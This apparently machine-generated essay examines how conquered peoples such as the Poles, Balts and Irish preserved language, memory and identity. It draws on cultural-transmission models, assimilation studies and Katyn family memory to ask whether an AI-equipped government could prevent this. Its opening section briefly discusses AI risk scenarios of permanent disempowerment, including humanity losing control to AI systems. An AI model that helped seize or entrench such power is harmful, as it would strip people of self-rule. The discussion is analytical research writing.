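# How Subjugated Peoples Kept Language, Memory and Identity Alive, and Whether AI Could Stop It

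## What must survive for a people to regain self-rule

Several conquered peoples have regained self-rule after generations under foreign government. Poland lost its statehood in 1795 and regained it in 1918. Most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Soviet Union in 1991. Jews established a state in 1948, almost nineteen centuries after Rome destroyed Jerusalem. The foreign rulers had armies, police and laws, and in modern times schools and censors too, but enough people still wanted a state of their own when the chance came.

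A government that used advanced artificial intelligence to watch every household, write every textbook and answer every child's questions might stop parents and teachers from passing on the language, memory and identity that earlier rulers failed to stamp out. No government has carried this through, so the outcome is unknown, but the older cases show what such a government would have to stop.

### Why permanence matters

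AI risk researchers use the term existential catastrophe for an outcome that permanently destroys or drastically reduces humanity's future potential. Extinction is the obvious example. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over their affairs and the means of regaining it. Disempowerment could happen without anyone dying, and it need not begin with a sudden disaster.

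A permanent dictatorship is worse than a temporary one mainly because people could never rebuild. A forty-year dictatorship can kill millions, but the survivors and their children can recover after it ends. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that ranks world problems, calls permanent dictatorship "a fate as bad (or even worse) than extinction", although its own rough calculation puts the chance of it below 1%.

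Some writers on AI doubt that disempowerment is as bad as extinction. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people may well go on living comfortably while AI systems hold the power, and *Levels of Doom* notes that some people would not consider this a bad future. Both discuss humanity losing control to AI systems, but the idea also applies when one group of humans uses AI to rule another, because subjects who live well may stop caring who governs them. Earlier empires acted on this idea. According to Bartkowski's *Poland*, a history of nonviolent resistance to the partitions, Russia abolished serfdom in its share of Poland in 1864 partly to win the peasants away from the Polish landowners.

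### The four cases

| People | Loss of self-rule | Recovery | The opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poles | 1795, third partition by Russia, Prussia and Austria | 1918 | Defeat or collapse of all three empires in the First World War |
| Irish | English conquest complete by 1603; end of the separate Irish parliament in 1801 | 1922, for 26 of 32 counties | Guerrilla war of 1919–1921, then a treaty with Britain |
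| Estonians, Latvians, Lithuanians | 1940, Soviet occupation and annexation | 1991 | Breakdown of the Soviet Union |
| Jews | 70 CE, Roman destruction of Jerusalem and the Temple | 1948 | British withdrawal from Palestine, after a United Nations vote for partition |

The dates simplify the events. Rome already controlled Judaea before 70 CE, and Judaea rebelled again in 132. Germany held the Baltic states from 1941 to 1944, between two periods of Soviet rule.

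A more serious problem is that all four peoples regained self-rule, so their cases can show how a people's hopes of it survived but not how likely a conquered people is to recover. The Old Prussians, a Baltic people whom the Teutonic Knights conquered in the thirteenth century, had lost their language by the early eighteenth century and never governed themselves again. Many other peoples also lost their language and never regained self-rule, and they left fewer records.

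### Language, memory, identity and the claim

A people can lose any of four parts of its culture while keeping others. Language is what people speak at home and in public. Memory is what they know, or believe, about their own past. Identity is a person's sense of belonging to a particular people. The claim to self-rule is the belief that this people has a right to govern itself. People may hold that belief privately, or a state may record it in law.

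Masuria, in what was then German East Prussia, is the standard example of a region whose people spoke a nation's language but didn't identify with that nation. Most Masurians spoke Polish and lived next to Poland. *Polish-Speaking Germans?* (Blanke, 1999) describes how they nonetheless identified with the German state, voluntarily and almost unanimously, over a long period. In 1920, after the First World War, the region voted on which country to join, and fewer than 1% of its Polish speakers sided with Poland. The Red Army's advance into Poland that summer hurt the Polish side, but it can hardly account for so low a figure, and Polish activists also made little headway in the calmer years that followed. Masuria had never belonged to the Polish state, and its people were overwhelmingly Protestant, while most Poles were Catholic. Even in largely Catholic Upper Silesia, about a third of Polish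 speakers voted for Germany in 1921.

Most people in Ireland had stopped speaking Irish well before self-rule in 1922, but they still thought of themselves as Irish. For many centuries, Hebrew was a language of prayer and study that hardly anyone spoke at home.

Memory of a former state can survive without helping a people's claim to self-rule. Polish peasants remembered the old Polish state as the country of the lords who had owned their labour. Wincenty Witos, a leader of the peasant movement, recalled that most peasants feared a restored Poland would bring serfdom back. Molenda (1991), in *The Formation of National Consciousness of the Polish Peasants*, finds the same fear in peasants' diaries and letters up to the First World War, and notes that the partitioning powers encouraged it by crediting their emperors with ending forced labour. In 1846, peasants in Galicia, the Austrian share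 of Poland, killed more than 1,000 nobles.

Molenda therefore splits peasant national feeling into two stages. In the first, people hold to their language, parish, land and local customs, and will fight anyone who attacks these. In the second, they come to see themselves as living in a subjugated country and want an independent state. The stages overlapped in practice, but the gap between them could last for generations. A peasant in the first stage might defend Polish prayers against a German schoolmaster yet dread the return of a Polish state.

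A people's claim to self-rule can survive after they lose the freedom to express it. Most Western governments never recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, so the three countries continued to exist in law even though their citizens could not safely say so in public.

### Will, capacity and an opening

None of this brings a state back by itself. A people that regains self-rule has generally met three conditions:

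1. Enough of its members still want self-rule.
2. They have the capacity to organize, which takes leaders, trained people, money and some way of reaching one another.
3. An opening arrives, because the ruling power collapses, loses a war or decides that staying costs too much.

Poles rose in 1794, 1830 and 1863 with plenty of will and, in 1830, a regular army, but they lost each time because they lacked a favorable opportunity. That opportunity came from outside, with the First World War. *Historiography on World War I in Poland* quotes Roman Dmowski, the chief thinker of the nationalist movement, as saying that the war far exceeded the most daring Polish hopes, with one of the partitioning powers unfit to fight and the other two opposed by all the remaining great powers.

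Bartkowski, who thinks historians have undervalued peaceful resistance, agrees that the First World War, rather than the resisters, ended the partition of Poland. But he doubts that Poles could have joined three separately governed territories into a working state so fast without the "organic work" of the preceding decades, when they built Polish schools, banks and societies under foreign rule. Although this can't be proved, it is hard to see who would have staffed the new state otherwise.

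In 1920 the people of Masuria had an opening to leave Germany but almost no will to do so. When an international commission offered them a vote, they chose to stay. Ireland is harder to fit into this pattern, because Britain had just won a world war and had not collapsed. The Irish did much to create their own opening by making British rule harder to maintain, which suggests that a great deal of will and organization can partly offset a ruler's strength.

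A people's language, memory or claim passes to the next generation through carriers, which are people, institutions and objects such as parents, teachers, priests, books, songs and exiles. Carriers mostly sustain the will to regain self-rule, but they also add some capacity, since a secret school is also an organization. They rarely do much to bring about the opening, which tends to depend on wars and on the ruler's own troubles. A government with advanced AI might block recovery by preventing openings, or by leaving nobody who wants to use one. 80,000 Hours concentrates on the first possibility. It argues that outside rivals, internal resistance and the death of dictators ended earlier totalitarian regimes, and that AI could conceivably help a ruler against all three.

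### An identity that spread

A conquered people may not keep a finished identity intact until liberation, though Dmowski believed something like this about Masuria. He admitted that few Polish speakers in East Prussia thought of themselves as Poles, but expected many of them to acknowledge their Polish nationality soon after Polish rule began.

Poland as a whole had no finished national identity to preserve when it was partitioned. Before the partitions, the political nation consisted of the nobility, roughly a tenth of Polish speakers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Bartkowski reports an estimate that in 1870, three generations after the state disappeared, only around a third of Polish speakers considered themselves Polish.

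That number is an estimate rather than a survey result, and it goes back, by way of a later book, to the historian Tadeusz Łepkowski. Łepkowski (1968), in *La formation de la nation polonaise moderne*, warns that any such figure is highly contestable because it depends on how much national feeling a person must show to be counted. He still asks whether the share around 1870 was one in ten or one in eight, and answers that it was much higher. He also reckons that peasants made up three quarters of Polish speakers. If everyone in the remaining quarter felt Polish, a total of one third means that about one peasant in nine did too. If only four fifths of that quarter did, the peasant share rises to between one in five and one in six. The estimate is therefore compatible with Łepkowski's view that nationally conscious peasants were surely a minority but not a rarity.

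Historians disagree about when most Polish peasants developed a national consciousness. In *Świadomość narodowa polskich chłopów w XIX wieku* (2004), a survey of Polish scholarship since 1945, Krisań finds that some historians date its beginnings to the rising of 1794, others to the end of serfdom in 1864, and others to the twentieth century. Some see the turning point in 1918 and others only in 1945. The disagreement is partly political. Marxist historians tied national feeling to class struggle, while scholars close to the peasant movement wanted to see peasants as the makers of the nation. Molenda argues that peasants came to want a Polish state only during the First World War and the first years of independence. He relies on Stefan Kieniewicz, a leading historian of the subject, who judged that a peasant patriot was still the exception in the early twentieth century.

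Whichever of these dates is right, far more people held the claim to self-rule in 1918 than in 1795. The meaning of "Polish" had also changed. *From the nation of the nobility to the nation of all social strata* (2023) describes a shift during the nineteenth century from a political nation of nobles to an ethnic one, in which language and religion mattered a great deal. Kamusella (2025) argues more bluntly in *Polish language and nation* that people began to equate the nation with all speakers of Polish only in the late nineteenth century, although Polish schools teach that the nation in this sense is a thousand years old. Janowski (2020), in *A Real Brain Twister*, accepts the general direction of the change but thinks it was much less clear-cut than most accounts suggest.

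People did pass the claim to self-rule down without a break from 1795 to 1918, then, but their numbers grew and what they passed on changed. At its lowest point, such a claim may be held by only a small minority, which can make it look easy for a ruler to end. Shrinking that minority is not enough, because it can win over millions within two generations.

### Old nations or modern ones

The Polish argument is part of a general dispute about how old nations are. Two of its main figures, Ernest Gellner and his former student Anthony Smith, debated it at Warwick University in 1995.

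Gellner took the modernist side. He argued that in farming societies culture mainly marked a person's rank, and few people expected rulers and ruled to share one. In industrial society, people move around and work with words and documents, so everyone needs a standard written culture, which only a large school system can supply and usually only a state can pay for. People whose culture differs from that of the offices and schools around them face constant humiliation, and they become nationalists. In his view, a nation does not need an older past. In *Do nations have navels?*, he compares such a past to Adam's navel, which Adam could have lived without. His example is the Estonians, who had no name for themselves as a people around 1800 but created a flourishing national culture during the nineteenth century.

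Smith, in *Nations and their pasts*, replies that this is half the story. He agrees that most nations are recent, but argues that general theories of industrial society can't explain why one population produces a national movement and its neighbour does not, or why ordinary people respond when intellectuals call on them. He says the explanation requires looking at the ethnic ties, myths and memories that existed beforehand. He responds similarly to Benedict Anderson, who described the nation as an "imagined political community" and traced it to the reading publics that commercial printing created. Smith accepts the word "imagined" as long as it isn't taken to mean unreal, since Chartres cathedral also came from people's imaginations. Gellner answered that half the story was enough, because if the modern process can produce some nations by itself, the ancient ingredients cannot be essential.

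The Polish evidence partly supports each of them. A mass nation formed in roughly fifty years through newspapers, schools and parties, much as Gellner would expect. But it also drew on a fairly uniform language, a common church and the memory of some eight centuries of statehood. Łepkowski thought this memory set Poland apart from peoples who had never had a state. The effort to build a Polish nation failed in Masuria, which had the language but not the church or the statehood.

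The more Gellner is right, the more the future of a people under foreign rule depends on who runs the schools, and a ruler who holds them long enough might produce a different nation from the same children. Smith's view gives more weight to what the children have already heard at home. Russian and German schools had decades to assimilate Polish peasants and failed with most of them, though Gellner could fairly answer that being taught in a stranger's language is the sort of humiliation that makes nationalists. Molenda counts schooling and military service among the things that could awaken Polish feeling in a village, but adds that both could equally turn peasants into Russians or Germans.

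## How identity passes between generations, and how this is measured

Gellner and Smith disagreed about how far a school can override what children hear at home. To weigh the two influences, social scientists distinguish vertical transmission, in which parents pass on language, beliefs and identity directly, from oblique transmission, in which teachers, priests, neighbours and broadcasters do so from outside the family. Scholars of biological and cultural evolution put both into equations in the early 1980s. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) added parents' choices to these equations.

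### The family and the street

In the model, each parent has one child, and the population consists of carriers of some trait, such as Polish identity, and everyone else. A carrier succeeds in teaching the trait to the child with probability d. If that fails, the child copies an adult picked at random from society, and a share q of those adults carry the trait. The chance that the child grows up as a carrier is therefore

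d + (1 − d)q

If d is 60% and q is 30%, this gives a retention rate of 72%, meaning that 72% of carriers' children carry the identity as adults.

Other people's children can also pick up the trait, if their own parents' teaching fails and they then copy a carrier. Once these gains are set against the losses, the carriers' share of the population changes at the rate

q(1 − q)(d − d′)

where d′ is the success of family teaching among the non-carriers. If d and d′ are fixed, the group that teaches better at home grows until the other has vanished. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, a review of the field, make the same point about models with more than two groups. But real minorities have lasted for many centuries, so something must be missing.

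What Bisin and Verdier added was that parents adjust their effort. They assume that parents care about their children's future but judge it by their own tastes, so a Polish mother wants a Polish child even if the child would be just as happy as a German. Teaching takes time and money, and sometimes it is dangerous. Parents in a large majority can leave most of the work to the street, because a child who copies a random adult will probably copy someone like them. Parents in a small minority can't rely on this. In a simple version, where each extra bit of teaching costs more than the last, the parents' best choice is

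d = (1 − q)V

where V measures how much they mind having a child of the other kind. As q falls, d rises. The minority stops shrinking when both groups teach equally hard, which happens when its share of the population is V/(V + V′), with V′ measuring how much the other group's parents mind. If minority parents care a third as much as majority parents do, the minority settles at a quarter of the population.

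The model is too simple to serve as a forecast. If both groups care equally about passing on their culture, the formula has each settling at half the population, so a conquered people that began at 1% would grow to 50% through parental effort alone, which is hard to believe. The model leaves out force, money and prestige, which usually favour the ruler. The more believable part is that parents have more reason to teach their culture at home when it is becoming less common outside.

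In a variant that Bisin and Verdier call "It takes a village to raise a child", however, a parent's teaching works only if the child also meets another adult who carries the trait. The chance that parents pass on the trait directly is then q²(1 − q)V, where q is the share of the population that carries it. If V is 1 and carriers make up 10% of the population, parents succeed directly less than 1% of the time, compared with 90% in the simple version. In this variant, a group that starts below a certain size dies out because its parents get so little help that they stop trying.

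Language is probably closer to this variant, since children need people to talk to, whereas a private sense of being Polish depends less on other people. Parents can also choose some of the people their children spend time with, by living among their own people or sending the children to a particular school. Bisin and Verdier find that this choice makes a minority more durable. A parish or a secret school can work in the same way, by surrounding children with adults who are mostly carriers, even though few adults outside it are.

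### Five generations

Poland's partition lasted 123 years, or about five generations of 25 years. The table shows how many carriers remain, out of every 100 at the start, if the retention rate stays constant and each generation is the same size as the last.

| Generation | 90% retention | 70% retention | 50% retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | 81 | 49 | 25 |
| 3 | 73 | 34 | 13 |
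| 4 | 66 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 59 | 17 | 3 |

If one child in ten in each generation does not keep the identity, people in a village would hardly notice the change from year to year, but after five generations the village would have lost about two fifths of those who hold it. If only half of the children keep it, the identity is almost gone within a century or so.

The table leaves out births. If carriers raise three children per couple to adulthood instead of two, their numbers grow by about 5% a generation even at 70% retention, though their share of the population may still fall if other families are just as large. The table also leaves out converts, such as the peasants who joined the Polish nation. And it assumes that a language or memory is never regained once a family stops passing it on, although people sometimes recover one from books after their parents failed to teach it.

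The table shows how high retention has to be if a people depends only on its own children, but it can't be used to reconstruct what happened in Poland.

### What a government can change

In the original model, children copy adults at random, so q is the carriers' share of the population. But a government that appoints the teachers and licenses the newspapers can give some adults more influence over children than others. The families in a village may all be Polish while the schoolmaster, officials and newspaper are German. It is therefore more useful to define q as the share of carriers among the people outside the family who influence a child. A government can reduce that share without changing any adult's mind.

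Suppose that family teaching succeeds 70% of the time and half of the outside role models are carriers. Retention is then 85%, and 44% of the carriers remain after five generations. If the government drives q to zero, retention falls to d, which is 70%, and only 17% of the carriers remain after five generations.

That assumes parents go on teaching as before, but Bisin and Verdier expect them to adjust. With V at 0.7 and half the role models carriers, parents choose a d of 35%, which gives a retention rate of 67.5%. If the government removes the remaining carriers from public life, parents double d to 70%, and retention rises to 70%. A government can therefore strengthen an identity by attacking it more harshly, but only when parents care a lot and are free to respond.

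A government can also lower d by fining or imprisoning parents, questioning children about what they hear at home, or keeping them in boarding schools for most of the year. If such penalties double the cost of teaching in the example above, parents cut d back to 35%. With no carriers outside the home, retention is also 35%, and about one carrier in 200 is left after five generations. If d also falls to zero, no carriers are left after one generation.

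Earlier governments mostly tried to change q, since officials could inspect schools far more easily than homes. Some also intervened in the home, and surveys of families from the Soviet period indicate roughly how much parents still managed to tell their children.

These calculations all treat identity as something a person either has or lacks. In other models it is a matter of degree, and each child ends up somewhere between their parents and the average of the people around them. Bisin and Verdier note that everyone drifts towards the same middle as long as the groups influence one another and parents' influence stays fixed. A people could lose its distinct identity this way without anyone deciding to leave it. Parents may respond by acting more Polish than they feel, to offset outside influence. In one model in the review this only slows the blending, but in another it can drive the groups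 further apart with each generation.

### When two languages compete

Mathematicians have modelled language shift, a community's change from one everyday language to another, separately from identity. Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, imagine a population in which everyone speaks either language X or language Y. People switch to a language more readily when it has more speakers and higher status, meaning better social and economic opportunities for those who speak it. If x is the share of people who speak X, and s is the status of X on a scale from 0 to 1, then x changes at the rate

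dx/dt = c(1 − x)xᵃs − cx(1 − x)ᵃ(1 − s)

The first term represents people switching from Y to X, and the second represents people switching from X to Y. The constant c sets the overall speed of switching. The exponent a determines how strongly a language's number of speakers affects whether others switch to it. When a is above 1, a language that loses half its speakers loses more than half its ability to attract new ones.

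Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to data on endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Scotland, Wales, Bolivia, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. The value of *a* was roughly the same everywhere, at 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Status varied more. It lies between 0.26 and 0.46 in the examples they plot (Scottish Gaelic, Quechua and Welsh). A status of 0.5 would mean equal standing with the rival language.

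Under these assumptions, one language eventually replaces the other. Solving the equation for the tipping point shows that a low-status language needs a large majority of speakers to survive. With a at 1.31, a language with a status of 0.4 declines unless about 79% of people speak it. With a status of 0.26, it needs about 97%. A conquered people can therefore be a large majority in its own country and still lose its language if the jobs and the courts use another one.

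Abrams and Strogatz fitted their smooth curves to limited data. Where they had only one census, they inferred the past from the ages of the speakers, and for Quechua in Peru they used the share of Catholic masses held in the language. They chose languages already in decline, so a good fit can't show that decline is inevitable. They acknowledge that bilingual societies exist, but suggest that in most of these the two groups lived apart until recently. They find that two languages can coexist if a government keeps raising the weaker one's status as it declines, and cite Quebec's support for French as an example of how policy can slow a decline.

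The model's most obvious gap is that it has no bilingual speakers. In *Interlinguistic Similarity and Language Death Dynamics* (2005), Jorge Mira and Ángel Paredes added them, along with a measure of how similar the two languages are, using Galician and Spanish as their example. If the languages are similar enough, a stable bilingual group can form and keep both alive. But in some other models with bilingual speakers, one language still dies out unless someone intervenes to support it.

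Bilingualism can help a people under foreign rule keep its language, or it can be a stage in losing it. Much depends on whether bilingual parents speak the old language to their children. A census total includes everyone able to speak the language, so it won't show for decades whether parents are passing it on. The ages of the speakers, as in the Irish census figures, are often more informative than the total.

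### Measuring the effects of state pressure

Identity is harder to measure than language. People may hide it from officials, and officials may offer only the answers that the government wants. Researchers therefore often look at choices that people make for other reasons, such as whom they marry, what they name their children and how they vote. To measure a policy's effect on identity, they also need a comparison group that was not subject to the policy but was otherwise similar.

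Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, found one in the American Midwest. Germans were the largest immigrant group in the United States, and in 1900 the immigrants and their children made up more than 10% of the population. They ran many private schools that taught in German, and some public schools in cities such as Cincinnati and Indianapolis were bilingual. After the country entered the First World War in 1917, anti-German hostility led to new school laws. By 1923, a total of 23 states had barred foreign languages from elementary schools, either as the language of teaching or as a subject.

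Ohio and Indiana were the only states whose laws singled out German. Fouka compared them with neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky, which passed no such laws. Within each state, she compared children young enough to be affected by the ban with people who had already left school. If the gap between these age groups in Ohio and Indiana differed from the gap across the border, the ban is a likely cause. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of trends they shared. She followed the same people through later censuses and used army enlistment records from the Second World War.

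The ban seems to have had the opposite of its intended effect on children with two German parents. They were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry other German Americans, and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the American army in the Second World War. They also gave their own children more German names, a shift that Fouka compares to choosing Adelbert instead of Ted. *Backlash* (Fouka 2020), the journal version, reports the same three effects, but their size is less certain. A summary by SIOE, a society for research on institutions and organizations, gives an effect of about 1 point on marriage and about 10 points on volunteering.

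The details fit the Bisin and Verdier model fairly well. The backlash was stronger in counties where Germans were a smaller share of the population, as expected if parents try harder when they get less help from outside. It was also stronger where there were more Lutherans, whose church had strongly emphasized schooling in German. In *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, Fouka (2023) presents figures on church schools, Sunday schools and German-language services as direct evidence that communities made up for what the schools had stopped teaching.

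But children with only one German parent reacted less, or in the opposite direction. Fouka finds no clear effect on assimilation for the group as a whole, only a wider gap between the children of mixed marriages and the rest. Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer studied how English-only school laws affected immigrant children in general, and according to SIOE they found very little effect on fluency, time in school or military service. A policy can therefore strengthen identity among a minority's most attached members while those with weaker ties assimilate, with hardly any change in the average.

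The stronger identity did not save the language. The Supreme Court struck down the bans on foreign languages in private schools in 1923, after about four years. But most of the church schools that had taught in German for generations never went back to it, and the number of high-school students learning German never returned to its pre-war level.

Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine after defeating France in 1871, lost the territory to France in 1918, and held it again from 1940 to 1944. Both states tried to impose their own language and loyalties there. The 1871 border had cut through areas that were much alike, so Sirus Dehdari and Kai Gehring (2022), in *The Origins of Common Identity*, compared places just inside the annexed area with places just outside it. Today, after decades of pressure from both states, people on the annexed side have a stronger regional identity as a result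 and want more autonomy for their region. The local Germanic dialects have nonetheless lost most of their young speakers, as German did in the Midwest.

The clearest evidence that a state can teach children the views it wants comes from China. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new high-school textbooks province by province, so students of nearly the same age studied different versions. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students and compared those who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones. The new books made students more favourable to China's system of government and more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended, according to official documents about the reform. Evidence that the books changed behaviour was mixed.

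*La fabrique d'une nation* (Rohner and Zhuravskaya, 2024), a collection of economists' studies of nation-building, includes a chapter in which three members of the Chinese textbook team describe the result as successful indoctrination. That seems fair for the attitudes they measured, such as views on markets, but the reform was an easy test compared with turning Polish children into Germans. The state that introduced the new politics textbook was already educating the students, most of them were Han Chinese, the country's majority, and few of their parents had strong reasons to resist the change.

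The same collection has a chapter on that harder task, in which Francesco Cinnirella and Ruth Maria Schüler examine the schooling policies of Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian leader who unified Germany, and conclude that Germanization strengthened Polish identity.

Irena Grosfeld and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Cultural vs. Economic Legacies of Empires*, compared Polish towns on either side of the former imperial borders nearly a century after the partitions ended. Any sudden difference at these borders today probably comes from the empires. They found no lasting gap in income, education or trust in government, but people on the formerly Austrian side were more religious than those on the Russian side and believed more strongly in democracy. The main legacy on the Prussian side was a denser railway network, which helped towns grow and partly explains why people there vote for more liberal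 parties.

The study suggests that some habits last much longer than others. Religious practice, which families and parishes pass on together, still differs across a border that has not existed since 1918, while differences in schooling, which depends on what each new government provides, have disappeared. The study didn't measure how strongly people feel Polish, so it can't show whether one empire came closer than another to assimilating its Poles.

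### When pressure works

Backlash is only one possible result. Fouka's examples of success include nineteenth-century France, where schools helped turn speakers of many regional languages into French citizens, and Catalonia after the Franco dictatorship, where teaching in Catalan strengthened Catalan identity. American laws against foreign languages in general had no measurable effect. Prussia's Germanization and Turkey's secularization of its schools backfired.

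She concludes from these cases and from theory that assimilation through schooling is more likely to succeed when people can realistically meet the state's demands, when joining the majority brings benefits, and when the state punishes refusal consistently. French peasants' children who learned French could become clerks, teachers or officers, and few people afterwards told them that they were not really French. In Catalonia, the school and many homes encouraged the same identity. Parents have little reason to cooperate when the state demands a new identity but still treats those who adopt it as outsiders.

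In *Resisting Education*, Jean-Paul Carvalho, Mark Koyama and Cole Williams explain resistance as a trade-off. School gives children useful skills but also passes on the majority's culture. A minority that values its own culture highly may keep its children out of school, or let them learn less there, even though this lowers their incomes. A school that pushes the majority's culture much more aggressively may therefore change fewer children than one that parents tolerate, because parents may boycott it. The trade-off also implies that a government can weaken resistance by raising the rewards of schooling, without using more force.

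This makes backlash less reassuring, because a government that reads the same research could avoid provoking it. The government could offer good jobs and schools, avoid insulting anyone's religion, and let the old language fade because parents see no use for it. Masuria, whose Polish speakers chose Germany of their own accord, is closer to this than to repression.

The measured cases of backlash also come from governments with limited reach. Ohio could stop teachers from using German, but not grandmothers. These governments lowered q but left parents fairly free to raise d, so we can infer little from the results about a government that can also stop parents from raising d.

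### The peoples missing from the sample

Surviving peoples write most of the histories, and they usually credit their schools, priests and mothers. This survivorship bias can make any carrier look more effective than it was. For example, if 80 out of 100 conquered peoples had secret schools, and only 20 of those 80 survived while everyone else disappeared, the schools would look decisive because every surviving people had them, even though only a quarter of the peoples with schools survived. Nobody can calculate the real figure because there is no complete list of conquered peoples.

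Old Prussian, an extinct language that left some written records, shows that printing books in a language doesn't guarantee that children will keep speaking it. Lutheran printers in Königsberg published three Old Prussian catechisms between 1545 and 1561 so that pastors could teach people in words they understood. The language still died out about a century and a half later, when plague and famine in 1709–1711 killed many of its remaining speakers. The catechisms are now among the main sources for linguists who study it.

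Old Prussian also shows how long such a decline can take. About 17 generations passed between the end of the Teutonic conquest in the 1280s and the disappearance of the language. If 80% of speakers' children had kept the language in each generation, about 2% of the original number would have been left by the end. After only five generations, the length of Poland's partition, a third would have remained. A historian writing at that point might well have called the Prussians survivors. Some of the peoples we now call survivors may simply have had a chance to recover before their decline was complete.

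Polabian, a Slavic language related to Polish, lasted until the eighteenth century in the countryside near Lüneburg in northern Germany. Its speakers were farmers with no state of their own and no schools or printed literature in the language, and they had only the family and the village to pass it on. Around 1725 Johann Parum Schultze, a farmer and innkeeper, wrote down what he could of it. He remarked that once he and a few others in his village had died, nobody there would know the Polabian word for a dog.

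Livonian is a language related to Estonian, from the coast of what is now Latvia. German crusaders conquered its speakers in the thirteenth century, but most of their descendants came to speak Latvian, the language of neighbours who were also under foreign rule. In the twentieth century, the remaining speakers lived mainly in fishing villages along the coast. The Soviet authorities made that coast a closed border zone and restricted fishing, and many families left. Grizelda Kristiņa, widely described as the last native speaker, died in Canada in 2013. By then a small number of people had learned Livonian from older relatives, recordings and books, and at least one couple in Latvia has since raised a child in it.

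## How families passed on forbidden memory

A family can pass on a memory with a photograph and a few sentences, without the years of daily conversation that children need to learn a language such as Livonian. The family needs no teacher or printing press, and officials rarely hear what a grandmother says at bedtime. But the memory depends on a handful of people, who may be too frightened to talk or may die before the children are old enough to ask.

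### Katyn

In the spring of 1940 the NKVD, the Soviet political police, shot nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners, including army officers, policemen and reservists who had been teachers or civil servants. Poles call the killings Katyn, after the Russian forest where mass graves were found. The German occupiers announced the discovery in 1943, and a Soviet commission blamed Germany for the killings the next year. Propaganda in the Soviet Union and its satellites repeated this version until communism fell (Cichocka, 2021, *Remembering the Katyn Massacre*).

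The victims' families found small ways to contradict the official account of Katyn. During the war, those under German occupation could print death notices in newspapers, because Germany wanted to publicize a Soviet crime. Communist censors later kept the subject out of print. *The Katyn Massacre* (2020), from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), describes how families then put the dead men's names on family tombstones, although the bodies lay elsewhere. After the Stalinist terror had passed, some chose more explicit inscriptions, such as "killed in Katyn". Families also kept papers and keepsakes at home. *Pamięć archiwów rodzinnych* (Łagojda, 2019) uses these to reconstruct what happened to the families.

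A parent can evidently teach a child that something matters while hardly talking about it. For *The agency of genocide victims in the lives of their relatives* (2025), Krupa-Ławrynowicz and Latocha interviewed 60 relatives, including Małgorzata Książek-Czermińska, who never met her father. Her mother gave her the name that the couple had agreed on for a girl before he left for the war. Her mother also kept a pencilled letter that he sent from captivity in November 1939. She found it too painful to say much about him, but her daughter once saw her sitting motionless with the letter on her lap and understood that it was the first thing to save in a fire. Książek-Czermińska now shows the letter to her own sons and grandchildren.

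Other mothers passed on less. Some widows hid from their neighbours that their husbands had not come back from the East, and many went without a survivor's pension. Romuald Sikora's mother preferred to imagine that her husband was still alive somewhere, so Sikora searched for his father without telling her.

From the 1970s, families had more help in passing on the memory of Katyn. Majchrzak's *We Demand the Truth about Katyn!* describes illegal commemorations from 1974 onwards in a part of a Warsaw cemetery known as the Katyn Valley. People also gathered there on 11 November, the anniversary of independence in 1918, which the communist authorities did not recognise. In July 1981 activists secretly put up a monument, and "unknown perpetrators" removed it the same night with heavy equipment. An underground booklet about the massacre went through 32 editions in twelve years. A child who had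 heard the story at home could now hear it again in church or read it in a pamphlet, and was less likely to dismiss it as a family legend.

The interviews probably make family memory look stronger than it was, because all 60 relatives had agreed to talk about Katyn, and families that told their children nothing would be missing. In *Losy rodzin katyńskich w pierwszym okresie po tzw. wyzwoleniu*, Kurczab also questions the accepted picture of how these families fared just after the war and aims to clear it of myths.

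### Knowing a history and believing it

Estonian children under Soviet rule learned two histories of their country. Tulviste (1994), in *History taught at school versus history discovered at home*, contrasts the official version, which schools taught systematically, with a banned one that each child had to piece together from parents and other adults, family photo albums, and surviving books from the 1920s and 1930s. The two versions conflicted most sharply over 1940. Schools taught that Estonian workers had risen against their government and that the country had then asked to join the Soviet Union, while many children heard at home that the Red Army had occupied it.

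The American psychologist James Wertsch found in the 1990s that ethnic Estonians knew the official account of 1940 well but believed the unofficial one. *Is It Possible to Teach Beliefs, as Well as Knowledge About History?* (Wertsch 2000) distinguishes mastering an account (knowing it and being able to repeat it) from appropriating it (accepting it as one's own). A student who has only mastered the official history can still get full marks, so a government that judges its schools by exam results may wrongly conclude that students believe what they write.

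In interviews with six Estonians, the official account of the past came out as a connected story, while the unofficial one heard at home was a loose set of anecdotes that contradicted particular official claims. An Estonian child who knew little about the diplomacy of 1940 could still doubt the textbook if one relative remembered the Soviet tanks. If the anecdotes worked mainly as rebuttals, a government that left 1940 out of its lessons might have given them less to rebut, though the Soviet Union never tried this in Estonia.

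Six interviews can show that a person may know one history and believe another, but not how common this was. The timing also matters, because by the 1990s the Soviet version had lost its authority and few Estonians would have wanted to admit that they had once accepted it. Schooling does sometimes change beliefs, as the Chinese textbooks that Cantoni and colleagues studied did. Estonian parents had an unusual advantage because many had seen the events that the textbook got wrong.

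### Parents who said nothing

In the Soviet Union under Stalin, many parents decided that everyone would be safer if their children knew less. The historian Orlando Figes worked with Memorial, a Russian organisation that documented Soviet repression, to collect their stories for *The Whisperers* (2007). *Forbidden Memories* (2008), a review in the Dublin Review of Books, describes how families scribbled over the faces of arrested relatives in portraits and destroyed their letters. In the transmission model, fear made family teaching less successful without any official having to enter the home.

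Crowded housing made private talk even harder. One woman grew up in a Moscow apartment of 36 rooms, each with at least one family, and shared a room of 12.5 square metres with nine other people. Neighbours quarrelled over food and noise, and some denounced one another to the police to settle these quarrels.

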